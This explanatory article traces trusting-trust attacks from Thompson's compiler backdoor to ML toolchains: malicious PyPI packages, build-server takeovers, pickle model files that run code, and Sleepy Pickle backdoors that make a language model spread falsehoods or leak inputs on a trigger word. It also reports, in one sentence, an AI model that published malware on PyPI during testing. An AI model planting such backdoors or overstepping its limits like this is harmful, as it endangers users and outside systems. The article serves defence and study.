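# Trusting-trust attacks on machine-learning toolchains, dependencies and accelerator firmware

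## What is a trusting-trust attack, and which tools does machine learning take on trust?

A trusting-trust attack is a compromise of a build tool that inserts malicious code into what the tool builds, including later versions of the tool itself, and leaves no trace in source code. The standard example involves a compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary code a processor runs. Someone can read every line of a program's source, find nothing wrong, rebuild the program, and still get the malicious version, because the compiler reinserts the malicious code. The name comes from a lecture that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave in October 1983 on receiving the Turing Award.

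A machine-learning toolchain is all the software that turns source code, data and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) into a running model. It includes packages from the internet, a training framework, a data loader, file formats, one or more compilers, a driver and the software inside the chip. Most people who train or run models have read very little of their toolchain and have built even less of it themselves. Whether this should worry them depends on how far Thompson's argument, which concerned one compiler on one operating system, applies to machine learning.

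### The Multics evaluation

The idea is about a decade older than the lecture. In the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, tested the security of Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large computer. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described how an intruder who had got in once could make sure of getting in again through a hidden way in, which they called a "trap door". The usual word now is backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition is called the trigger, and it might be a secret password or a particular pattern in a model's input.

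An intruder with access to the system's binary files could patch a trap door directly into them. The patch would not appear in the source code, but the next recompilation would erase it. Customers knew this, and Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract for Multics required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself.

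A trap door in the compiler defeats the remedy. The innermost, most privileged part of Multics was written mostly in the language PL/1, and so was the PL/1 compiler itself. An intruder could alter the compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled one of the privileged modules. Because the compiler also compiles its own source, the alteration could reinsert itself each time the compiler was recompiled. Karger and Schell added that an assembler, which translates at a lower level, would work just as well. They estimated that the attack would cost perhaps five times as much as the break-ins they had priced, and remarked that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much nominal.

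Karger and Schell proposed the compiler trap door but did not build it. Instead, they ran a simpler test of the distribution chain by planting a trap door in the Multics development system at MIT and checking whether it reached other sites. They disarmed it so that it could do harm only if one instruction was changed. Honeywell shipped it to an Air Force machine at the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but according to their later account, nobody found it until about a year after the report appeared, when an odd error code turned up during a security audit at a General Motors site. The compiler idea also influenced US government policy. The government's criteria for its highest class of secure system came to require that developers generate new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control.

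### Thompson's three steps

Thompson had read the Air Force report but could not remember what it was. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the printed version of the lecture, credits an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asks readers for the reference. Karger and Schell later sent him a copy. Thompson himself made the attack work and explained it in three steps.

The first step is a program that prints its own source code. The program stores its text once, as data, and prints that data once as ordinary code and once as the stored data. This avoids the need for asecond copy inside the first, a third inside the second, and so on without end. Thompson pointed out that another program can easily write a self-printing program, and that a self-printing program can carry any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest. He would need both properties later.

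The second step shows how a compiler can retain a fact that is no longer in its source. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C. C programmers write `\n` in text to mean a new line, and the compiler source handles this with what amounts to a circular rule, which returns `\n` when it meets a backslash followed by an n. The rule works because the existing compiler binary already contains the right number for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The old compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, so the programmer first writes the character's numeric code, 11, then builds and installs the compiler, and only then changes the source to the circular form. The number 11 is now absent from the source, but it remains in the binary and is carried into each new binary compiled from it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

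Step three puts a backdoor where the 11 was. Thompson altered the compiler so that, when it met the source of the Unix login program, it produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. On its own this would not have lasted, since anyone glancing through the compiler's source would have seen the addition. So he added a second alteration, aimed at the compiler's own source, which used the self-printing trick to insert both alterations into any new compiler. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the clean source. In outline, the installed binary then did this:

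```
while reading source text:
    if the text is the login program:  add the secret password
    if the text is the compiler:       add these two rules
```

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ..." He said that he could equally have targeted an assembler, a loader (which places a program in memory so that it can run) or the microcode inside a processor, and that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

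### The original code, run again

Thompson kept the program, and by his own account nobody asked him for it for forty years. Russ Cox then requested it and ran it on an emulated copy of Sixth Edition Unix, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The program consisted of two files, 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and Cox was surprised mainly by how small it was.

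The real code substitutes text, rather than working on the compiler's internal representation of a program as he had imagined. After the compiler reads each line of input, the code compares the line with a few fixed strings. One of them, `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, occurs in the login program, and there the code appends a few statements that accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. To find the compiler's own source, it first looks for one distinctive line. It looks for two more common lines only after finding that one, because they might also occur in unrelated programs. It inserts calls to its own functions at those places and writes out its complete text at the end of the file. If a programmer has the compiler display the text at this intermediate stage, where the additions would be visible, the code does nothing.

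Cox built two compilers, one clean (10,724 bytes) and one with Thompson's additions (12,918 bytes), and used each to compile the same clean compiler source. Each produced a binary the same size as itself. The altered compiler's output differed from it in a handful of bytes, only because the binary contained the name of the source file. When that output compiled the source again, the result was an identical copy. Cox then installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean sources, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

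A little notation makes the result plainer. Write *C*(*s*, *b*) for the binary that comes out when compiler binary *b* compiles source *s*. Let *s* be the clean source of the compiler, *g* the good binary and *e* the evil one. Then

*C*(*s*, *g*) = *g* and *C*(*s*, *e*) = *e*.

Both equations hold for the same *s*, so even a reader who understands *s* perfectly cannot tell from it whether a user has *g* or *e*. Rebuilding the compiler with itself to see whether the output stops changing does not distinguish them either, because it stops changing in both cases.

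The trick also works on a modern compiler. Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler that replaced the text "hello, world" with "backdoored!" in any program that printed it. He deleted his changes from the source, confirmed that the source was clean, and rebuilt the compiler, but the new compiler still replaced the text.

Thompson did release his compiler once. From the many tellings of the story, Cox concludes that Thompson arranged for another Bell Labs group, PWB, to copy it, and that the group's login program then acquired the backdoor. A bug partly gave the attack away. Each time the compiler compiled itself, one stored string grew by a byte, and the PWB programmers noticed that their compiler was getting bigger. They eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found out what had been wrong. All the accounts agree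 that the backdoor spread no further. The founding example was therefore a working attack on real users, but it took place inside a single company, under the supervision of Thompson, who could have stopped it at any time.

### What the attack needs

Thompson's moral is broader than his demonstration. The attack worked because four conditions held together, and it fails if any one of them does.

The attacker must control one binary that other people will use to build software. Thompson already did, because his colleagues got their compiler from him. An outsider would need to break into a supplier, bribe someone there, or become a supplier.

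The altered tool must also keep recognising its targets as their source changes. A plain text match breaks easily. If a Unix maintainer had renamed the variable `pwbuf`, the next build of the login program would have lacked the backdoor, and no one would have noticed. Cox found that the code could not have worked on the previous edition of Unix, because that edition's compiler used a slightly different rule to decide which files to preprocess. An attacker can include several patterns, but this requires more code and creates more chances of a visible mistake.

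Self-reproduction means that a compromised tool passes its compromise on to its successor. It has to be nearly perfect over many generations, because even a small error can expose the attack. In the PWB episode, the compiler gained one extra byte per generation, which was harmless but made its size change in a way programmers could see.

Last, the victims must have no independent way to get a clean tool. In the notation above, *e* survives only as long as every compiler that anyone uses on *s* descends from *e*. Go's developers avoid this closed loop by never requiring the compiler to compile itself. Each release is built with an earlier one, back to Go 1.4, which is a C program, so anyone can repeat the chain and compare the result with the official binaries. Cox concludes that a binary-only backdoor cannot hide in that cycle. This seems right for the cycle, though the chain still begins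 with whatever C compiler built Go 1.4. Victims can also use a second, unrelated compiler to check for a backdoor, through a test called diverse double-compiling.

### Three things that are easily confused

Malicious source code contains the attacker's code in its text, so a sufficiently careful reader could find it, even if it is obscure or well disguised. Thompson's compiler was briefly in this state, after he wrote the additions and before he restored the clean source.

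A malicious build produces a compromised binary from clean source. Thompson's compiler did this to the login program, and an intruder can do it by patching a binary on a build server after compilation. Reading the source won't reveal the attack, but rebuilding it with a sound compiler will produce a clean program, and comparing the two binaries will expose the difference. Comparing their hashes is enough, since a hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The comparison requires a reproducible build, one that gives bit-for-bit the same output whenever someone builds the same source with the same specified tools. Harmless details can prevent this, as the embedded file name did in Cox's experiment.

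A trusting-trust attack, in the strict sense, is a malicious build that reproduces itself. The source is clean, but rebuilding it with the existing tools produces the same malicious binary, with a matching hash. Only a tool that does not descend from the infected ones will reveal a difference. A cryptographic signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, does not help either, because a supplier with a corrupted compiler will sign the corrupted output in good faith.

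The distinction matters for judging evidence as well as for choosing defences. Slipping malicious code into a popular package is serious, but it is not Thompson's attack, and counting it as one would make the attack look far more common than anyone has shown it to be. Cox notes that attackers have little need for Thompson's method while so many easier ones work. Programmers run strangers' code from public package collections, and almost nobody checks that the binaries they download match the published source.

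### The layers under a model

Thompson's other possible targets (assembler, loader, microcode) resemble some of the layers beneath a neural network today. A developer writes a training program in Python and installs a framework such as PyTorch from a package index, an online collection of libraries. The framework's dependencies, the packages it needs, usually install automatically with it. A data loader reads the training examples and feeds them to the model in batches. After training, the program saves the weights in a model file. An ML compiler such as XLA, TVM or torch.compile turns the model's graph of operations into fast code for an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a GPU. That code calls the chip maker's libraries and passes through the chip maker's assembler. The driver connects the operating system to the accelerator. Firmware is software that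 runs on the accelerator itself, beneath the operating system and driver, and manages the chip.

Outsiders have some chance of finding malicious source code in a layer if they can read its source, and some chance of catching a malicious build if they can also rebuild it. The table shows which layers outsiders can read and rebuild for a model on NVIDIA hardware.

| Layer | Can outsiders read its source? | Can outsiders rebuild it? |
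|---|---|---|
| Package index | Usually, for the open-source packages it carries | Usually, though most users install prebuilt binaries |
| Framework | Yes, for PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow | Yes, but the build relies on closed NVIDIA libraries |
| Data loader | Yes, where it belongs to an open framework; no, where a company keeps its own | As for reading |
| Model file | The weights are numbers with no source text behind them | Only by repeating the training, for which outsiders seldom have the data or the computing power |
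| ML compiler | Yes, for XLA, TVM and torch.compile | Yes |
| Vendor libraries and assembler | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Driver | Kernel modules yes, user-space parts no | Kernel modules yes, user-space parts no |
| Firmware | No | No |
| Chip | No | No |

The driver row needs explaining because NVIDIA's "open-source driver" is only partly open. A driver has one part that runs inside the operating system's kernel and another that runs in user space, alongside ordinary programs. NVIDIA publishes the source of its Linux kernel modules with every driver release, under the MIT and GPLv2 licences, with build instructions. These are the only kernel modules that work on GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later. The user-space components are the same whether a customer chooses the open modules or the older proprietary ones. They include the driver's part of CUDA, the layer through which nearly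 all machine-learning software reaches an NVIDIA chip. When NVIDIA first released the open modules, Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022) noted that CUDA and the GPU's firmware remained closed. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, described the CUDA libraries as still closed.

Users who build the open kernel modules themselves still depend on NVIDIA's closed components. When NVIDIA announced the modules, it explained that all driver components must come from the same release, so a self-built module runs only with the matching closed libraries and firmware. A user who distrusts the latest closed components cannot keep an older set and combine it with a newer open module.

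Some of the work that an outsider might want to inspect has also moved from the driver into firmware. Many recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP's firmware now starts up and manages these GPUs by default, which the driver on the main computer traditionally did. The firmware comes with the driver as binary files. Alexandre Courbot (2025), in a Linux kernel patch titled *gpu: nova-core: firmware: process and prepare the GSP firmware*, calls it "a binary blob", which a bootloader on the GSP verifies, loads and runs. Even Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for NVIDIA hardware, depends on this firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the GSP files for Nouveau come from NVIDIA's proprietary driver package.

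Outsiders also cannot replace the program that runs below the GSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the GPU contains a separate security processor that starts from unchangeable memory inside the chip as soon as the power comes on. It must establish a chain of trust before any other firmware may run, and it has finished its own secure boot by the time the Linux driver loads. This makes it harder for an intruder to substitute firmware, but anyone who trusts the software above this processor must also trust code that NVIDIA fixed in silicon and that the chip's owner has no ordinary means of reading.

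The three-way distinction is of little use to an outsider for these closed layers. A customer who has only the binary cannot tell whether a malicious function came from the vendor's source, from a patch on the vendor's build server or from a corrupted compiler that the vendor trusts. The vendor's engineers can at least try to tell, and they are the people most likely to read the source, so an attacker outside the vendor still has a reason to keep it clean.

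Other vendors divide the stack between open and closed code differently. AMD publishes most of its ROCm software, including its compiler and assembler, and its Linux kernel driver is open source, so outsiders can read and rebuild layers that NVIDIA keeps closed. They cannot do the same with AMD's firmware. Phoronix put the AMD section of Linux's shared firmware collection at about 80 megabytes, covering everything from decade-old graphics cards to the Instinct accelerators that AMD sells for data centres. Google splits the compiler for its own accelerator, the TPU. It develops the general part of XLA in the open, but as of 2025 it supplied the TPU-specific part as a prebuilt library, libtpu. A TPU user could therefore read the code that rearranges a model's operations, but not the code that turns them into instructions for the chip.

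## How does malicious code get into machine-learning packages?

Attackers have repeatedly used the package index to deliver malicious code, even though it is among the easiest of these layers for outsiders to inspect. Most Python software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone with an account can upload packages. A developer who installs one package with pip, the standard installer, often receives dozens of dependencies written by strangers. An attacker can therefore get malicious code installed without deceiving the developer, as long as pip accepts a malicious package under a name already listed among the software's dependencies.

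### The torchtriton case

PyTorch offers stable releases and "nightly" builds, which contain the latest changes but come with fewer guarantees. In late 2022, the nightly builds for Linux needed a package named torchtriton, which contained Triton, a compiler that produces fast code for GPUs. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own index, and people installing a nightly build told pip to look both there and on PyPI. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python installers handle multiple indexes, recounts that PyTorch had never claimed the name on PyPI, and that somebody else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package.

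Pip now had two packages to choose from. According to Stufft, pip first lists the matching files from every index the user has configured. It drops files that don't match the user's hashes, if any were specified, then files meant for another platform or Python version, and takes the best of the rest, whichever index it came from. Reordering the indexes would therefore not have helped, and PyTorch's advisory is not quite right to say that PyPI takes precedence in such a case.

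"Best" here generally means the highest version number, which an attacker can set at will. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, lists the behaviour as a flaw (*CVE-2018-20225*) but marks the entry as disputed, because others regard it as intended and hold users responsible for combining indexes safely. LinuxSecurity gives the fake torchtriton's version as 3.0.0, before PyTorch itself had reached version 2.0. This kind of attack is usually called dependency confusion.

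Anyone who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 could have received the fake Triton package. PyTorch learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December and published an advisory the next day. Users of the stable releases were unaffected. The malicious binary ran only when a program imported (loaded) Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default.

When it ran, the binary collected the machine's name, the current user's name and the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. It read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It also read the folder that holds SSH keys, which let their owner log in to other machines. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. The binary sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS looks up the numerical address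 behind a website's name. Because almost every program needs it, a network that blocks unfamiliar uploads may still allow these queries.

The uploader claimed to mean no harm. The fake package's PyPI page said it was not the real torchtriton and was meant to discover dependency confusion, as a user pointed out in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum. A notice on the domain that received the data said the script sent only "metadata" such as the machine's name, but PyTorch found that the binary sent whole files, including private keys.

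SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* prints in full a statement of 1 January 2023 in which the uploader apologised for taking so much data. He said that he had reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December, had offered to hand over the package and had since deleted the data. One security researcher quoted in the article accepted that the attack was not malicious but thought it had crossed an ethical line. Another said that calling oneself a researcher does not entitle anyone to take SSH keys. Facebook could confirm or deny that the uploader reported the problem, but no outsider can check that he deleted the data. Whatever his intention, the people behind the more than 2,300 downloads that SC Media cites had to replace their keys.

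PyTorch removed the affected nightly builds and switched to a new dependency name, pytorch-triton. It also registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack, and asked PyPI for ownership of the old name. Such placeholders are common (NVIDIA uses them for its CUDA packages, according to the forum thread), but each one protects only a single name.

Stufft's more general remedy would make pip stop with an error when a package name appears on several indexes, unless the indexes declare that they carry the same project. It was still provisional in early 2026, pending working versions in PyPI, a second index and pip. In January, Ashutosh0x (2026) proposed a setting that would make pip stop at the first index with a match, and said that pip still chose the highest version across all indexes by default.

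### Publishing under the real name

Dependency confusion requires an unclaimed name, but an attacker who gains publishing rights to an existing package can add malicious code to the package itself. Checking package names carefully does not prevent this.

On 30 April 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, of PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles routine parts of training a model, such as the loop that feeds in batches of data. Lightning AI, which maintains the library, described the added code as consistent with "a credential harvesting mechanism" in an advisory listed as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. The company told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every exposed credential and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. When it last updated the advisory, on 12 May, it had not established how the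 attacker got in.

According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the attacker had taken over the publisher's account. Hopper (2026), in a handbook on Python tools, pointed out that neither malicious version matched a release on the project's GitHub page, where the newest was still 2.6.1 from January. He concluded that the attacker had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. Anyone reading the source repository would therefore have found nothing suspicious.

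The malicious code started when a program imported the library, which is among the first things a Lightning training script does, and ran in the background without visible output. Version 2.6.3 appeared 13 minutes after 2.6.2 with the same payload and small changes elsewhere, which Sonatype interprets as an attempt to evade detection. Socket, a company that scans packages, flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload, and PyPI then quarantined the whole project. Hopper puts Lightning's downloads at about 311,000 a day. At that average rate, there would be roughly 3,900 downloads in 18 minutes, though many would have been of older versions.

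The credential stealer in Microsoft's agent-framework, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, could run without the package being imported. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, published on 17 November 2026, installed a startup file. Python processes such files every time it starts, before running the user's program, so any Python program in the same environment would launch the stealer, even one unrelated to agents. Pip is itself a Python program, so even uninstalling the package could launch it, and investigators advised isolating affected machines before running Python or pip again. The framework still worked as usual because both versions relied on Microsoft's genuine core package.

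PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attacker uploaded a second about two minutes later, which stayed up for about eight minutes. The package had 192,534 downloads a month, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. TechRadar used an average of 287 downloads an hour to estimate that the malicious versions were downloaded about 150 times. That matches the first 31 minutes alone, and adding the second version's eight minutes brings the estimate to about 187. Nobody knows how many of these downloads led to a theft.

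The second upload also showed that quarantining a file does not revoke the attacker's publishing access. None of the companies that analysed the attack could explain how the attacker had obtained that access, and Microsoft had not commented when TechRadar reported on the attack. Earlier that year, in May, an attacker with valid publishing credentials had also uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's Python toolkit for Azure Durable Functions within 35 minutes. According to StepSecurity, none of them had passed through Microsoft's build system.

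### The build server

Many projects now build their releases automatically on a server rather than on a maintainer's computer. Whoever controls that server can change what users receive without access to the maintainers' accounts. PyTorch used GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs, such as tests, on machines called runners when somebody proposes a change to a project. GitHub provides runners, but projects can also attach their own, and PyTorch had attached several. GitHub advises public projects against this because strangers can propose changes to their code.

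In January 2024 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan published an account of how they had used one of these runners to reach PyTorch's releases. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* reports that they exploited GitHub's default settings, which let a person who has already had one change accepted propose another and have its jobs run without approval. Stawinski and Khan qualified by fixing a typo in a documentation file. Their next proposal included their own job, which PyTorch's runners ran.

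PyTorch did not wipe these runners after each job, so the two could stay on a runner and wait for the project's legitimate jobs, which brought temporary access tokens. They used those tokens to get longer-lasting ones, which together gave access to more than 90 PyTorch repositories, and keys for cloud storage that held PyTorch releases. Praetorian, the security firm where Stawinski worked, says this access was enough to upload malicious releases, add code to PyTorch's main branch and plant backdoors in other PyTorch projects.

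Stawinski and Khan demonstrated their attack on a live system but left out the last step. They added Stawinski's name to the title of an existing release and confirmed that they could write to the storage, though they did not know which users downloaded from it. They never tried to add code to the main branch. They inferred that this was possible because one of PyTorch's automated accounts could propose a change and another could approve it, which would have met the review requirement without a human.

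By their account, the repair was slow. They reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, which ran PyTorch's bug bounty programme. In October Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, but they disagreed, and the correspondence continued until December. Another researcher had run code on one of PyTorch's runners earlier that year.

Criminals have since completed a similar attack on elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data pipelines. In April 2026 an attacker proposed a change to the project and exploited a flaw in one of its GitHub Actions jobs to publish a malicious version, 0.23.3. TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month* includes the maintainers' statement. The same job also put the malicious code in the project's Docker image, a ready-made copy of the tool with everything it needs to run. According to Techzine's *Malicious Python package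 poses new supply chain threat*, the release stayed available for about twelve hours, far longer than either agent-framework version. A user noticed it and warned the maintainers.

Like Thompson's attack, an attack on a build server can leave the source code clean, but it doesn't reproduce itself, so rebuilding the package on a clean machine produces a clean copy.

Malicious packages can come from AI models as well as human attackers. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during security testing, and that the package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI removed it.

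### What the payloads did

The malicious versions of torchtriton, Lightning, agent-framework and elementary-data all collected credentials or files likely to contain them. None of the accounts cited here describes a payload that altered a model's weights or interfered with training.

Two of the packages, Lightning and Triton, would have put an attacker in a good position to tamper with models, because Lightning runs the training loop and Triton generates the code that the GPU executes. The attackers may have left the models alone because stolen cloud keys are useful whoever the victim is, while tampering with a model is useful only if the attacker knows what the model is for and gains something from its later behaviour.

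However, the absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators find credential theft partly because the data has to leave the machine, but a small change to a set of weights requires no suspicious connection. When Lightning AI published its May update, it was still working out everything the malicious code did. Sonatype found that the code also tried to download a second program from the attacker's servers, which could do things that an analysis of the package alone would not reveal.

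Stolen credentials can also help an attack spread, because those on a developer's machine often allow the holder to publish other packages. Sonatype found that the Lightning malware was designed to use stolen tokens to publish infected versions of any packages they gave access to. Replacing credentials after a theft is harder than it sounds. Aqua, the maker of the security scanner Trivy, did so in March 2026 but did not revoke all the old ones at once. The attackers struck again on 19 March, five days before the same group uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* notes technical similarities between the LiteLLM and Lightning attacks, and a claim of responsibility in that group's name, but nobody had verified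 the claim, and Safety warns that it might be a false flag.

The agent-framework stealer targeted stored passwords and also tried to make cloud services issue new tokens to the infected machine, although no one has confirmed that any service did so. If one had, changing the stored passwords would not have cancelled the new tokens, and the victim would also have had to review which machines may request them.

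The same stealer copied credentials for Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If a stolen token allows uploads, an attacker can use it to replace a model file that other people download. In some formats, opening the file runs any code it contains.

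## Why can opening a model file run someone else's code?

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program, and Python loads the file by running that program. Unless the loading software restricts what the program can do, whoever wrote the file can run code of their choice on the computer that opens it.

### A file made of instructions

Pickle records how to rebuild an object, because a format that held only numbers and text could not save everything that Python programmers want to keep. A trained model, for example, is an object whose parts belong to classes in some library, and Python has to call that library's code to restore them. A class can define a special method, `__reduce__`, that names a function and the arguments to give it. Python writes both into the file when someone saves the object, and calls the function when someone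 loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block of weights whose recorded function reads the numbers back in from a file.

The instructions run on a simple virtual machine inside Python. It uses a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to or take from. One instruction imports a function by name and puts it on the stack, and others add the arguments. Another takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the program stops, Python returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

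The machine itself does not limit these calls to functions that a model needs. The security company Trail of Bits shows this with a harmless example in *Never a dill moment* (2021), where it adds a function call to a pickle file that holds a short list. Fickling, the company's tool for inspecting pickle files, translates the result into ordinary Python:

```
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
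```

The second line is the original list. The first line was added, and it uses `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. Anyone who loads the file gets the correct list and also sees a greeting. An attacker would replace the greeting with other code.

Python's developers cannot fix this like an ordinary bug, because pickle has to call functions to restore the objects people use it for. Researchers have warned about loading untrusted pickle files since at least 2011. PyTorch nevertheless made pickle its official model format in 2018, and this effectively set the industry standard, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The risk is small when a team loads its own files, but greater on public sites, where most files come from strangers.

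### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, after excluding false alarms. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that 95 per cent of the flagged models used PyTorch. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one of them, goober2, in detail. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer.

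The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model from another account carried a notice not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible. JFrog let a decoy machine full of fake secrets connect to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. Users complained of a dangerous payload in another model from the second account, and Hugging Face blocked that model.

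JFrog's count is hard to interpret. The company says that the 100 models contained real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads on the site come from researchers and bug hunters showing that they can run code, for instance by opening the calculator. Criminals may therefore have planted well under 100 of the files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or less than 0.04 per cent.

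In February, ReversingLabs (2025), another security company, announced that it had found two more malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Both contained a reverse shell, but PyTorch's standard loading function would not open them because they were compressed in an unusual way. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. It reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

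*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged suspicious issues in about 51,700 models. Flagged models need inspection, but they aren't necessarily malicious. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in popular recent repositories and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that legitimately use a Python function that attackers also use.

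Developers often use models that have been flagged as unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database and searched for their names in open-source code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 per cent, in more than 5,000 repositories. This suggests that a warning on a model's page has limited influence on the people who use the model. It does not show that thousands of projects run malware, because the database may include false alarms.

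### Sleepy Pickle

The payloads that JFrog and ReversingLabs described in detail gave an attacker control of the victim's computer. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates Sleepy Pickle, an attack on the model itself. The attacker adds code to a pickle file that contains a sound model. When the victim loads the file, the added code changes the model in memory, either by overwriting some of its weights or by replacing the functions that handle its input and output. The weights on disk do not change.

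Trail of Bits tried this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Using a method for editing single facts in a model, it computed a small change to the weights that made the model claim that drinking bleach cures the flu but left its other knowledge intact. The company says such a payload can add less than 0.1 per cent to the file's size. The code also checked the computer's time zone and altered the model only if it matched the target, so a tester in another time zone would have seen no change.

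In a second demonstration, the altered model had a backdoor that secretly recorded users' inputs and returned them when a document contained a secret trigger word. Since the stolen data leaves through the application's normal output, a firewall is unlikely to stop it.

Sleepy Pickle resembles Thompson's attack in that the part people would inspect is clean. The stored weights are identical to the publisher's because the attack changes the model only when it is loaded, much as Thompson's backdoor entered the login program only when it was compiled. Trail of Bits similarly compares the attack to malware that enters a program through its build instructions instead of its source code.

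However, the attacker's instructions are still in the pickle file, so anyone who examines the instructions as well as the weights may find them. The altered file's hash will also differ from the original's. An attacker can get around the hash check by putting the instructions in a separate file. Trail of Bits points out that a pickle file containing no model can corrupt other models if the victim loads them together. The victim would then be running an altered model even though the model file was genuine and its hash matched.

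Basic Sleepy Pickle does not reproduce itself. If the victim trains the model further and saves it, Python writes a new file without the added instructions. The second part of the Trail of Bits article describes a variant, Sticky Pickle, whose payload copies itself into the new file. This self-copying makes it the closest parallel to Thompson's compiler among attacks on model files, though it too is a laboratory demonstration.

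### Scanning a file before loading it

A scanner looks for malicious instructions without running them. Most scanners compare the functions a file imports with a list of dangerous ones, a list of safe ones, or both. A list of dangerous functions is bound to be incomplete, because Python's many libraries contain functions that can do the same harm indirectly. The scanner must also find every set of pickle instructions that the loading software would run, including any inside archives and compressed files.

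Liu and colleagues tested how well scanners detect the routes by which loading a model runs pickle instructions, and the functions that an attacker could misuse. In five widely used machine-learning libraries, they identified 22 such routes, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. They also found 133 such functions, and 89 per cent of these got past even the best scanner. The researchers reported the gaps to the companies concerned.

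The two models that ReversingLabs found exploited another difference between scanning and loading. Their pickle files were damaged after the malicious part. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a damaged file produced an error instead of a security warning. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the payload before reaching the damage. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to handle such files.

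Scanners also raise many false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless models, about a quarter. Fickling, which permits very few functions by default, flagged 99.6 per cent of the harmless models it scanned. With this many false alarms, users have little reason to heed the warnings.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to judge a file by how it uses a function rather than by the function's name. It lets the normal loading software locate the pickle instructions, simulates the risky ones, and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which classifies whether they look like part of rebuilding a model. In three runs, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in the test set and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. The older scanners did much worse, but Qin and colleagues assembled the test set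 themselves. DITTO's users also have to trust the language model's judgement, and an attacker who knew that DITTO relies on one could try to write a file that misleads it.

### Restricting what a file can do

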